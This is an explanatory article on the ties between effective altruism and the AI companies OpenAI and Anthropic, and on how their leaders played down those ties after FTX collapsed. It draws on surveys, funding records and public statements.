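# How Anthropic and OpenAI distanced themselves from effective altruism after FTX

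## Effective altruism and what it means to disavow the label

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010 among Oxford philosophers and American charity researchers. Its donors, members and ideas later helped build two leading artificial intelligence companies, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). Since late 2022, leaders and employees of both companies have denied that connection or played it down.

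Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was effective altruism's best-known donor until the exchange failed in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. He had said he set out to get rich in order to give the money away, so his crimes discredited the movement as well as him.

Distancing here means any public statement that denies, narrows or plays down a connection to EA. Some forms of it are much easier to defend than others, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what EA consisted of.

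### The idea and its institutions

GiveWell, the oldest of the institutions, predates the name "effective altruism." It researches charities and recommends those that do the most good per dollar. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded it in 2007, when they left jobs in finance and raised $300,000 from former coworkers. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, the two belonged to a group of eight friends who were trying to decide where to donate, and the private foundations they asked for help refused to share what they had learned.

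In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in Oxford. Its members publicly pledge to give money to effective charities, usually at least 10% of their income. It started with 23 members (Giving What We Can, 2024) and had more than 7,000 eight months before FTX failed, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* (2022). People kept signing after the scandal, and by mid-2026 it had 11,028 members, according to Giving What We Can's *A powerful community of effective givers*. A sister organization, 80,000 Hours, is named after the length of a working life and advises people on which careers do the most good.

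Seventeen people chose the name "effective altruism" on 3 December 2011 while setting up the Centre for Effective Altruism, but they adopted no official definition. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) later proposed one with two parts. The first is using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and the second is using the findings to try to improve the world. "Good" here means, at least tentatively, everyone's wellbeing counted equally. The definition includes no duty to make sacrifices, and 80% of the movement leaders surveyed in 2015 wanted to leave such a duty out. MacAskill also argues that including one would put off people who do not believe in strong obligations to help others.

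Most of the large grants came from Open Philanthropy. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion.

Effective altruism came to AI through its method for choosing causes. Coefficient Giving (2025) compares causes on importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little money it already attracts) and tractability (how much more money would help). AI might endanger everyone, and few philanthropists were funding work to make it safe, so it did well on importance and neglectedness. The grantmaker started funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Many in the movement had also come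 to accept longtermism, the view that affecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. When Open Philanthropy divided its work between two chief executives, it put AI risk and pandemics on the "longtermism" side under Karnofsky, and global health and farm animals on the other.

Ordinary members changed their priorities more slowly than the funders. Global health and poverty dominated the early community surveys, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*. In Rethink Priorities' 2019 survey, AI risk still ranked third, behind global poverty and climate change. Between 2022 and 2024, only AI risk and animal welfare gained support, according to *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*. Respondents chose whether to take part in these surveys, so the direction of change is more trustworthy than the exact ranking. In April 2025, 80,000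 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* committed the group's new work to the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.

AI has not displaced effective altruism's other causes. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP in an interview that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but that global health has for many years received much more money (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, eNCA, 2026).

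### Who belongs

None of these bodies runs the movement. Robinson's centre supports it without directing it, and eNCA reports that the movement has no leader or spokesperson. Nobody admits or expels members. On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, a reader responded to a post called *You can just leave EA* by saying it was unclear what leaving would mean in practice.

Belonging to effective altruism can therefore mean holding its ideas, taking part in its community, working for or taking money from its organizations, or using its name. Many people do only one or two of these.

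Agreeing with the movement's ideas is by itself a poor test of whether someone is an effective altruist, because the movement states them so broadly. Its introductory website, *Find the best ways to help others*, lists four: that helping others is important, that everyone deserves equal consideration, that helping more is better than helping less, and that resources are limited. The heading says that readers probably agree already. By that standard, most of the public would count as effective altruists. Accepting money from a funder linked to the movement is also a poor test. Coefficient Giving has funded campaigns to loosen zoning rules in New York and California, and a housing campaigner can take that money without being an effective altruist.

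Giving What We Can publishes a list of people who have signed its pledge, with each signer's name and month of joining. This is the nearest thing effective altruism has to a membership roll. Being on the list is good evidence that a person once meant to act on the movement's ideas, but weaker evidence that they call themselves an effective altruist, since the pledge is only a promise to donate part of their income.

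### Four claims and what would refute them

Because belonging has several meanings, so does denying it. Four claims often run together in interviews and press statements, although each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would refute it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| "I do not identify as an effective altruist" | The speaker's own use of the label at around the same time, in public or in private | Old statements, a pledge, an EA spouse, agreement with the ideas |
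| "I never did" | One dated statement, from any earlier year, in which the speaker took the label | A single conference visit, or a job at a group with EA funding |
| "This company is not an EA organization" | A charter, mission statement or self-description that makes EA the company's purpose | Effective altruists among the founders or staff |
| "This company has little to do with EA" | A large share of early money, founders, board members or guiding ideas from the movement | A handful of employees who took the pledge |

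Suppose an executive wrote in 2017 of being an enthusiastic effective altruist, and a reporter asks about it in 2025. The old statement would refute the answer "I never identified that way" but not "I don't identify that way", because the executive could have changed their mind in eight years. Refuting the second answer would require evidence from about 2025, such as a message to colleagues in which the executive still used the label. If the executive still gave a tenth of their salary to buy malaria nets every year, the denial would look odd but could still be true.

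Whether a denial is false also depends on the wording of the old statement. If the executive had written only that effective altruism was an exciting set of ideas, "I never had any interest in it" would be false, but "I never called myself an effective altruist" could still be true if read strictly.

"I do not identify as an effective altruist" is therefore very hard to refute, and for the same reason a listener learns little from it. "This company has little to do with EA" is easier to check, because there are records of investors, founders and directors. But there is no agreed threshold for "little", so two people can accept the same list of ties and still disagree about whether the claim is true.

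"This company is not an EA organization" is a narrower claim than "this company has little to do with EA." *The term 'EA-aligned' carries baggage*, a post on the EA Forum, notes that a person signals allegiance by saying "I identify as an effective altruist", while an organization is more likely to call itself "EA-aligned". A company that has never described itself that way, and whose founding documents set some other purpose, has a fair case for the narrower claim even if many of its employees are effective altruists. Critics who respond by counting those employees are disputing the broader one.

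A true denial can also leave a false impression if someone asks about ties to effective altruism and the answer is about whether people identify as effective altruists. In September 2023 OpenAI told a journalist that "none of our board members are effective altruists". Two months later, Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) reported that three of the six board seats belonged to people with deep ties to the movement, among them Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee. Both statements could be correct, because people with ties to the movement may not call themselves effective altruists, and Toner had been advising people against using the label since 2014.

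### Keeping the ideas and declining the name

That advice appeared eight years before FTX failed. In *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*, Toner (2014) argued that feminism and secularism each answer a question, whereas effective altruism is itself a question: how can I do the most good with what I have? A person can work on a question without committing to any conclusion. Toner also objected that "I am an effective altruist" sounds like a boast that one is unselfish and good at it, while "I am a feminist" simply states a belief.

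A commenter objected that the movement has a method as well as a question, including being impartial between people and ready to compare all the options, and Toner agreed that a rewritten post should include this. Toner's proposed alternatives to the label included "aspiring effective altruist" and "member of the Effective Altruism movement". Somebody who followed the advice exactly would avoid the noun and still acknowledge their connection to the movement.

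The more general advice to "keep your identity small" comes from the programmer and startup investor Paul Graham. In *Keep Your Identity Small*, Graham (2009) observes that arguments about religion and politics rarely get anywhere, and proposes that this is because people cannot think clearly about anything that has become part of their identity. He therefore recommends letting as few things as possible become part of it: "The more labels you have for yourself, the dumber they make you." Graham thanks Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, for reading a draft of the essay.

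Graham allows that labels like "scientist" may be an exception, because they commit a person to following the evidence and not to any particular belief. Effective altruism ought to qualify if it is only a question, but it is also a community with conferences, funders and favored opinions, which turn a topic into an identity. Graham's advice is therefore a respectable reason to say "I do not identify as an effective altruist", but it does not justify falsely saying "I never did" or understating a company's ties to the movement.

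Other motives for avoiding the label came up in the replies to *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma*, a 2025 post on the EA Forum. One reader recalled that many people working in EA fields in Britain already declined the label before 2020. Another compared the problem to admitting to being a Christian in front of someone who has only ever met Mormons, where the word is accurate but gives the listener the wrong picture. A third thought people wanted to look like neutral judges, much as a baseball forecaster might keep quiet about supporting the Yankees. Another suggestion, specific to Anthropic, was that its staff disagree with the many effective altruists who doubt whether anyone should be building such powerful AI.

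One commenter also admitted to a less flattering motive, worry about status and future jobs, and said they might be presenting it as strategy. The post's author called "I don't do labels" a non-answer, since anyone can accept a label and then say how far it fits.

These accounts are anecdotes, but together with Toner's post they show that declining the label was common before it became convenient. A refusal today is therefore weak evidence of concealment. The evidence is stronger if the person used the label freely up to November 2022 and dropped it soon afterward, with no sign of a change in their views or work.

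People who share EA ideas or move in EA social circles but decline the label call themselves "EA-adjacent". The term became common enough that the staff who run the EA Forum announced one April Fools' Day that *It's the EA-Adjacent Forum now*, explaining that they worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism but were "not really members of the EA community". The term is hard to dispute but not very informative, since it can cover both a casual reader of the forum and someone who has spent a career in the movement's organizations.

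Organizations can also keep the ideas without using the name. Open Philanthropy's public announcement of its new name does not mention effective altruism. Neither does Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), which says the organization changed its name because it wanted to work with more donors and was being confused with better-known organizations. The old name did not contain the words "effective altruism" either, so the renaming is weak evidence of distancing. *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, a separate version for the EA Forum, included a question missing from the public version about whether the organization's relationship with EA had changed. It answered "Nope" and said that grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism would continue.

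## Ties between the labs and effective altruism before November 2022

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was donating on GiveWell's advice before the term "effective altruism" existed. By the time FTX failed, people from the movement had lived with Amodei, sat on OpenAI's board and provided most of Anthropic's funding.

A person's own words and donations are evidence of what they believed at the time. Living with or marrying a leading effective altruist is good evidence that someone knew the movement well, but weaker evidence that they shared its beliefs. Working for the movement's institutions is stronger evidence of shared beliefs than these personal ties, but weaker than words and donations. Funding is mostly evidence of what the funder wanted.

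| Date | Tie | Kind | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | Dario Amodei donates on GiveWell's advice and explains the choice on its blog | Belief | Strong for the ideas, no bearing on the label |
| 2009 onward | Dario Amodei and Amanda Askell sign the Giving What We Can pledge, 43rd and 67th | Belief | Strong for an early commitment to give |
| By 2017 | Dario Amodei advises Open Philanthropy | Work | Strong for close knowledge of the movement |
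| By 2017 | Dario Amodei shares a house with Holden Karnofsky | Friendship | Strong for closeness, weak for belief |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy grants OpenAI $30 million and Karnofsky joins its board | Funding, governance | Strong for a say in OpenAI's decisions, weak for its leaders' beliefs |
| 2017 | Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky write that EA excites them, and marry | Belief, family | Strong for her interest at that date |
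| 2018–2021 | Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner join OpenAI's board | Governance | Strong for two directors, not for the whole board |
| 2021 | Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz invest in Anthropic | Funding | Moderate, since the individual amounts are not public |
| 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried leads Anthropic's second funding round | Funding | Strong for reliance on EA donors, weak for the founders' beliefs |

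### Dario Amodei's early giving

On 3 June 2010 GiveWell published a guest post by Dario Amodei, then a physics graduate student at Princeton. In *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)*, Amodei (2010) wrote that he had given to groups in the developing world since 2006 and had found GiveWell in 2008 through a link on an economics blog. He called GiveWell the most useful resource he had found for deciding where to donate. He had given $10,000 through its fund and had to decide which charity should get it.

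GiveWell recommended 12 charities at the time, and six of them worked on health in poor countries. Amodei thought two of the six stood out. VillageReach improved the logistics of vaccinating children, and Stop TB gave governments money to treat tuberculosis.

Amodei began by comparing costs. GiveWell estimated that VillageReach averted an infant death for about $545 and that Stop TB averted a death for between $150 and $750, so the two were roughly equal. But Stop TB mainly treated adults, and Amodei thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's, because adults have deeper experiences and closer bonds with other people. By that weighting, Stop TB was two to three times more cost-effective. He granted that others could reasonably disagree.

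Amodei put more weight on execution, meaning everything that a cost estimate assumes will go right. Vaccines work if they reach the clinic, stay cold and are given to the child. VillageReach tracked its deliveries by phone, helped power the refrigerators and compared changes in vaccination rates against controls. He noted that it did not systematically check whether clinics gave the vaccines correctly. Stop TB supplied drugs to governments, which had to manage logistics, diagnosis and months of repeated treatment through several layers of officials. He could not see enough of that process to trust it.

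After those two comparisons he was close to indifferent, with a slight preference for VillageReach. What settled the matter was the effect on other charities. A donation, he argued, is also a vote on what the philanthropic sector should look like. VillageReach was small enough for GiveWell's donors to change its finances noticeably, and its success would teach other charities that careful, unglamorous work can attract money. Amodei gave it the full $10,000 and hoped to save the lives of 20 children. (At $545 each, the sum works out to 18.)

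Two founders of the movement's organizations then argued about his arithmetic in the comments. Toby Ord, who had launched Giving What We Can seven months earlier, objected that a child who survives lives the same adult years as a surviving adult, plus some adolescent ones, so counting years of life still favors saving children. Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, replied with survey evidence that people value a 20-year-old's life about four times as highly as a newborn's.

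Amodei's June 2010 post is strong evidence of how he thought about doing good at the time. He was explaining a decision about his own money, and he compared charities by lives saved per dollar, a method that effective altruists later made famous. A hostile article, *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026), presents the post as an illustration of how an effective altruist thinks. That describes his reasoning fairly, but Amodei could not have called himself an effective altruist then, because the name was not coined until 18 months later. The post also has nothing to do with AI.

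Amodei also signed the Giving What We Can pledge. The group numbers its members in the order they joined, and he is number 43. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who later worked at OpenAI and then was an early employee of Anthropic, is number 67. Wikipedia's article on the group lists Amodei among its notable members.

Both therefore signed when the pledge was obscure and could have done little for their reputations, so sincere belief is the most likely explanation. Neither signature shows whether the signer kept giving. Askell also had a family tie to the movement through her former marriage to William MacAskill, but this adds little evidence about her beliefs because she had signed the pledge herself.

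Amodei's interest in large-scale giving seems to have lasted. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he and Anthropic's six other founders were pledging to give away 80% of their wealth.

Amodei's contact with GiveWell continued after the blog post. In December 2012 GiveWell (2012) compiled notes on a conversation with a group that included Amodei, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, all of whom later became known for work on AI safety. One recorded conversation is only slight evidence of a tie, but it shows that Amodei was in touch with Karnofsky's organization more than four years before the two men had dealings at OpenAI.

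### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, payable over three years. Good Ventures, the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation, also lists the grant on its site.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains the reasoning behind the grant. Open Philanthropy received no shares in return. Karnofsky, then its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), close analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

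Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It thought that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and that if it did, OpenAI was fairly likely to be far more influential than groups that only studied the risks. In that case, an organization worried about those risks would want to be close to OpenAI already. This reasoning was a large part of the justification for the grant, which was much larger than Open Philanthropy's others in the field.

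OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the bigger arrangement in reply. It described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us" but also recorded an early disagreement. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed distributing AI as widely as possible, whereas Open Philanthropy thought that some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent misuse. Open Philanthropy did not mention effective altruism in its account of the grant, and the shared values it described concerned the effects of AI on society, so the grant is poor evidence that Sam Altman or OpenAI's other leaders were effective altruists.

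OpenAI also did not depend on Open Philanthropy's grant. Open Philanthropy said that OpenAI had significant income from elsewhere and that it was comfortable with the share of funding it was providing. Two years after the grant, Microsoft invested $1 billion. Without the grant, OpenAI would probably have had to raise money sooner or ask its other backers for more.

The board seat was a stronger tie because it gave the head of the largest EA-linked grantmaker a vote in running OpenAI and specific responsibility for safety. Open Philanthropy had sought the arrangement for that purpose.

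### Housemates, advisors and a wedding

Open Philanthropy disclosed at the end of its account of the grant that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

This evidence is unusually reliable because Open Philanthropy wrote it at the time, about its own executive director, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before publication. Neither organization had any reason to exaggerate how close they were, since their closeness raised a question about conflicts of interest.

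Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisors in concluding that OpenAI and Google's DeepMind were the two labs most worth getting close to. It did not say which advisors it meant, but at least two of its technical advisors worked for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI labs and safety organizations, and none of this implies that the grant was improper. But Amodei's advisory role meant that by 2017 he had a working relationship with the movement's main funder as well as a friendship with the person who ran it.

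Vox's *The AI industry’s civil war* (2026) describes the home as an "EA group house" and reports that both Amodei siblings lived there with Karnofsky in the mid-2010s. The 2017 disclosure lists Dario, but not Daniela, as a resident and does not describe the house. Vox's label is plausible, since one resident had co-founded GiveWell and two others advised its offshoot, but living there did not commit anyone to effective altruism.

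Friendship and work overlapped in much of the movement. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, depicts effective altruists in Silicon Valley as mostly working, living, partying and dating among themselves. Hao is a severe critic who also calls the movement's fervor "cultlike", and it is hard to verify that they "mostly" did so. But the OpenAI disclosure fits her description, because it shows a grantmaker, two grantee employees and a fiancée connected through one household.

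In August 2017, five months after the grant, Open Philanthropy stopped routinely publishing relationship disclosures and took down most of the old ones. It left a few online where people had already discussed them publicly or where they were important to the case for a grant. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives the privacy of staff and grantees as one reason for the change. The lack of disclosures for later grants therefore doesn't show that there were no similar relationships.

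Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei married later in 2017. On the themes page of their wedding website, they wrote that they were "both excited about effective altruism". Shultz quotes the line and links to an archived copy.

Daniela Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky is evidence that she knew what effective altruism was, but his career doesn't establish what she thought of it. Her words on their wedding page are better evidence, because she gave her own opinion there, used the movement's name and chose to associate it with her wedding. Her enthusiasm in 2017 is hard to doubt, but she was writing for friends and family, and she could be excited about the movement without calling herself an effective altruist.

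She joined OpenAI the following year, and both siblings became vice presidents there. Karnofsky did not work for an AI company until he joined Anthropic in January 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported.

### OpenAI's directors and safety staff

Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board after the three-year grant ended and left in 2021, the year his wife and brother-in-law announced Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner joined the board in September 2021. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and had helped set up a research center on security and technology at Georgetown University with Open Philanthropy funding.

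Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been an OpenAI director since 2018. By 2022 she was also a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that contained the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. Her institutional tie to the movement was closer than Toner's because trustees are legally responsible for a charity, so she was helping to govern the movement's central organizations and OpenAI at the same time.

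When FTX failed in November 2022, two of OpenAI's nine directors had strong ties to effective altruism. The board shrank to six over the following year as other directors left, so later descriptions of it make the movement's share look larger.

According to *Gods and Demons*, many members of OpenAI's safety group were early adherents of effective altruism. Hao does not name them or estimate how many there were, so the claim is hard to test, though Christiano's role at Open Philanthropy is one documented tie. On online forums where effective altruists and AI safety researchers met, people encouraged each other to take jobs at the leading labs, especially those they thought needed watching, such as OpenAI and DeepMind.

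Money also drew people into AI safety. According to estimates Hao cites, EA-backed funding for AI safety research exceeded $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. Open Philanthropy and Bankman-Fried's new philanthropic fund supplied much of the increase. New recruits replenished OpenAI's safety team, which had lost many members to Anthropic, and filled jobs at Anthropic.

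Many of those recruits may never have been effective altruists. Hao describes the AI safety community as a mix of EA-backed work and other schools of thought about catastrophe. Someone could join OpenAI or Anthropic from that community, worried a great deal about extinction but with no interest in malaria nets or in pledging a tenth of their salary. Counting everyone who worked on AI safety as an effective altruist would overstate both companies' ties to the movement.

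### Anthropic's first investors

By 2020, the Amodeis had come to believe that Altman was putting speed ahead of safety. They left OpenAI with about 15 colleagues to found Anthropic, according to Vox.

The new company needed far more computing power than most charitable grants could pay for, so it sold shares. Anthropic (2021) announced its first round, of $124 million, on 28 May 2021. Jaan Tallinn led the round. He had co-founded Skype and had long funded research on threats to human survival. Other investors included Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation that later became Polaris Ventures.

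Tallinn and Moskovitz were among the largest donors to causes that effective altruists favor, so the movement's money clearly mattered. But Anthropic did not publish how much each investor put in, so nobody can calculate the movement's share of the round from the announcement. Schmidt's investment shows that investors from outside the movement were also interested.

In the spring of 2022 Anthropic, which then had about 40 people, announced that it had raised $580 million in its second round, more than four times as much as in the first. Bankman-Fried led the round. The other investors Anthropic named included Caroline Ellison, who helped run his trading firm Alameda Research, and Nishad Singh, a senior engineer at FTX. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again.

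Bankman-Fried's companies supplied about $500 million of the second round, roughly 86% of that round and 71% of the $704 million Anthropic had raised across both rounds. Later investments diluted their stake to a little under 8% of Anthropic by the time FTX's bankruptcy estate began selling it in 2024.

Bankman-Fried traced his wealth to "earning to give", an idea from effective altruism that means taking a highly paid job and donating the proceeds. He said that MacAskill had persuaded him to do this over lunch when he was a physics student. *Gods and Demons* retells MacAskill's arithmetic for the idea, from a 2013 paper. A rich donor might pay for two charity workers, each at an organization ten times as cost-effective as the one the donor would otherwise have joined, and so do 20 times as much good as by working there. But half of the good from the donor's own charity work would have happened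 anyway, because someone else would have filled the job, so the donor is 40 times as useful. Hao considers the numbers arbitrary.

Bankman-Fried's Anthropic investment bought shares that could make a profit, so it was not a donation. At the start of 2022 he had announced a separate philanthropic project, the FTX Future Fund, which was to give away at least $100 million that year and as much as $1 billion. Either a desire for returns or a concern for safe AI could explain buying the shares, and the purchase alone does not show how much each motive influenced him.

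The funding is also weak evidence of what Anthropic's founders believed. Startups often take money from whoever offers it on good terms, and a few investors were willing to put in hundreds of millions. Dario Amodei's blog post and pledge, and Daniela Amodei's wedding page, are much stronger evidence that the founders shared EA ideas.

The investments are, however, strong evidence that Anthropic as a company had ties to EA. If a company that got a large share of its early money from the movement can't truthfully say it has little to do with EA, then Anthropic couldn't have said so in November 2022, because of FTX's investment alone. The funding evidence is weaker for OpenAI, since the $30 million it received from the movement was a small part of its funding by then and its ties were mainly through directors and safety staff.

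Anthropic could still fairly have said that it was not an EA organization. When it announced each of the two funding rounds, it called itself "an AI safety and research company", said its purpose was to make AI systems more reliable, steerable and easier to interpret, and did not mention effective altruism.

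## After the FTX collapse: the first denials, November 2022 to October 2023

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after a run on deposits exposed an $8 billion shortfall in customer accounts. Effective altruism had lost one of its largest donors, and one of Anthropic's main shareholders was now bankrupt. Many people in the movement concluded that its name had become a liability. Surveys from before and after the collapse only partly support that conclusion.

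### Damage inside the movement

Rethink Priorities was already running its 2022 survey of the effective altruism community when FTX failed. Together with the Centre for Effective Altruism, it added questions about the crisis, which 1,312 people answered in December. On a ten-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower than they remembered it being at the start of November.

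Among the 951 people who gave both ratings, 43% had become less satisfied, 53% had not changed and 4% had become more satisfied, according to the comments on *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, the Centre's June 2023 summary of the survey evidence. The Centre concluded that the collapse had not changed attitudes much overall. Several readers disagreed, and one pointed out that people who stay in a community rarely give it low scores, so a half-point drop is a large part of the range that respondents use.

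The crisis gave 58% of respondents concerns about central organizations such as the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy, but only 25% had new concerns about the movement's principles. Meanwhile, 38% said they were now less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism publicly. Even if that 38% included everyone with new concerns about the principles, about a third of the group reported no such concerns.

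*Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports a survey of 398 people conducted between December 2023 and January 2024, about a year after FTX collapsed. It found that 31% had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, 6% had permanently stopped promoting them, and 2.5% had stopped donating. FTX was probably not the only cause, because the survey also followed the crisis on OpenAI's board. Among the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 13% named FTX as a very important reason, and 22% named the way the movement chooses its causes.

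Both surveys mostly reached people who were still involved, so they may understate the damage. The recruitment figures look worse. The rate of new Giving What We Can pledges fell by about 70% in the year after the collapse, and the movement's newsletter went from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150. Some of that decline may be due to the loss of FTX's money, which had helped pay for outreach, rather than to disgust at the scandal.

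### A scandal that most of the public missed

Hardly anyone outside the movement had an opinion of effective altruism that the FTX collapse could change. In a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans, 22% said they were familiar with effective altruism, but *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* (2023) explains why that figure is far too high. Many people say they know a term because they recognize the words in it, and the number drops sharply when researchers ask them to explain it. In a later survey, 8% of Americans claimed to have heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a phrase the researchers had made up.

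| Survey of US adults | Said they had heard of EA | Had probably heard of EA |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 (6,130 people) | 19% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 1–3% |
| July–September 2024 (4,890 people) | 12% | under 1% to 2% |
| February–April 2025 (about 5,600 people) | 12% | 1–2% |

The ranges depend on how good an explanation the researchers required. None of these surveys shows a large rise in awareness after FTX failed, even though the failure was front-page news.

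Even people who knew of the movement seldom connected it with the fraud. Between November 2022 and February 2023, interviewers on university campuses spoke to 233 students who had heard of effective altruism. Only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what it meant or where they had heard of it. Some others probably knew about the link but didn't mention it, since the interviewers did not ask directly about their worries.

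Opinion among the few who knew the movement stayed mostly favorable. Rethink Priorities surveyed 4,890 adults for *Pulse 2024*, and fewer than 1% could clearly explain effective altruism. Of those people, a few dozen at most, 51% viewed it positively and 38% negatively. In the 2025 survey, 65–70% were positive. Rethink Priorities also found that people who had heard of FTX rated effective altruism lower than people who had not, so the scandal probably hurt the movement's reputation among the very few people who knew of both.

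Anyone who dropped the label for fear of the general public's reaction therefore overestimated the danger. However, executives at AI companies mostly answer to investors, journalists, officials and engineers, who are much more likely to have heard of both effective altruism and FTX. One reader of the Centre's summary asked whether anybody had surveyed machine-learning researchers or the San Francisco technology scene, and was told that no such survey was planned. The Centre had also heard that FTX had especially alarmed people who work in policy, but it had no data to confirm this.

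The business press linked effective altruism to both FTX and OpenAI. In the Fortune newsletter *Effective altruism promises the greatest impact—but it has a fundamental flaw*, Vanham (2024) described the movement's "Icarus-like rise and fall" and called the two companies its corporate champions. Such articles gave AI executives who read them more reason to avoid the effective altruism label than the public surveys suggest.

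### Anthropic's bankrupt shareholder

Anthropic had a more concrete problem, because FTX's $500 million investment now belonged to bankruptcy administrators, who had to turn it into cash for the exchange's creditors. Soon after the collapse, EA Forum users were asking who would end up controlling Anthropic. One commenter replied in *If FTX is liquidated who ends up controlling Anthropic* that this depended on company documents that were not public, and that the shares might not carry voting rights. The commenter also guessed that the administrators would struggle to recover anything close to what FTX had paid.

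That guess was badly wrong, because investors wanted to put money into Anthropic. In February 2023, three months after FTX failed, the Financial Times reported that Google had invested about $300 million, according to the trade site Unlock-BC. Potential buyers of FTX's stake spent several months studying confidential information about the company. In June, the administrators' bank told bidders that the sale was on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Said to Halt Sale of Stake in Buzzy AI Startup Anthropic* (2023).

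Because of the delay, Bankman-Fried's company still owned Anthropic shares throughout his trial and when he was convicted. By February 2024 the administrators were counting on the shares to help repay every customer. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) estimated that the stake could sell for well over $2 billion. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, some customers objected to the sale, and a judge approved it after FTX reached a compromise with them.

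In March 2024, the administrators agreed to sell most of the stake for $884 million. According to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*, the main buyers included a company tied to the government of Abu Dhabi, which took nearly $500 million worth, and the trading firm Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's first employer, which took nearly $100 million. The sales eventually brought in $1.34 billion, more than two and a half times what FTX had invested. The court documents show that Jane Street was one of several buyers, although Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, attributes the whole $1.34 billion to it.

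The FTX estate's stake embarrassed Anthropic, but it was not a continuing tie to effective altruism. Bankruptcy administrators want the highest price for what they sell and have no interest in the movement's philosophy. Anthropic also could not have removed the estate as a shareholder by disowning the movement.

The embarrassment also did not stop Anthropic from raising money. Amazon said in September 2023 that it would invest up to $4 billion, and Google agreed to up to $2 billion the next month, while FTX's estate still held its shares. The simpler explanation is that both investors wanted a stake in a leading AI company and did not much care who else had bought one, though Anthropic's distance from the movement may have reassured them.

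### Dario Amodei's answer on Hard Fork

On 21 July 2023, a month after the sale stalled, the New York Times podcast Hard Fork released an interview with Dario Amodei. He said he did not consider himself an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it", as Shultz quotes him. An interviewer had reason to raise the subject, since Bankman-Fried and Amodei had moved in the same circles and shared a concern about powerful AI. Grigera Naón reports that mutual acquaintances introduced them shortly after Amodei left OpenAI.

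Amodei's claim, "I do not identify as an effective altruist", is the hardest of the four to refute. He is not known to have used the label around that time. His pledge, blog post and advisory work were all at least several years old by then, and he did not call himself an effective altruist in any of them.

He did not say he had never identified that way. The same evidence would not strictly refute that claim either, but the claim would have sounded very odd coming from the 43rd person to sign the movement's best-known pledge.

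Amodei was also speaking about himself and not about Anthropic, which had substantial ties to effective altruism. Much of the company's early money came from donors linked to the movement. Many of its early and senior employees identified as effective altruists or had worked for the movement's organizations, according to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, a later post on the EA Forum.

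Shultz considers the answer part of a pattern of evasion and writes that the Amodei siblings are "full of it". This is too harsh a verdict on the 2023 statement alone. His evidence about Dario Amodei mostly shows a long-standing interest in the movement's ideas, which Amodei conceded by saying he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". The quoted words give a fair idea of Amodei's opinions but leave out how close he had been to the movement's leading people, including the co-founder of GiveWell, who was his brother-in-law and former housemate.

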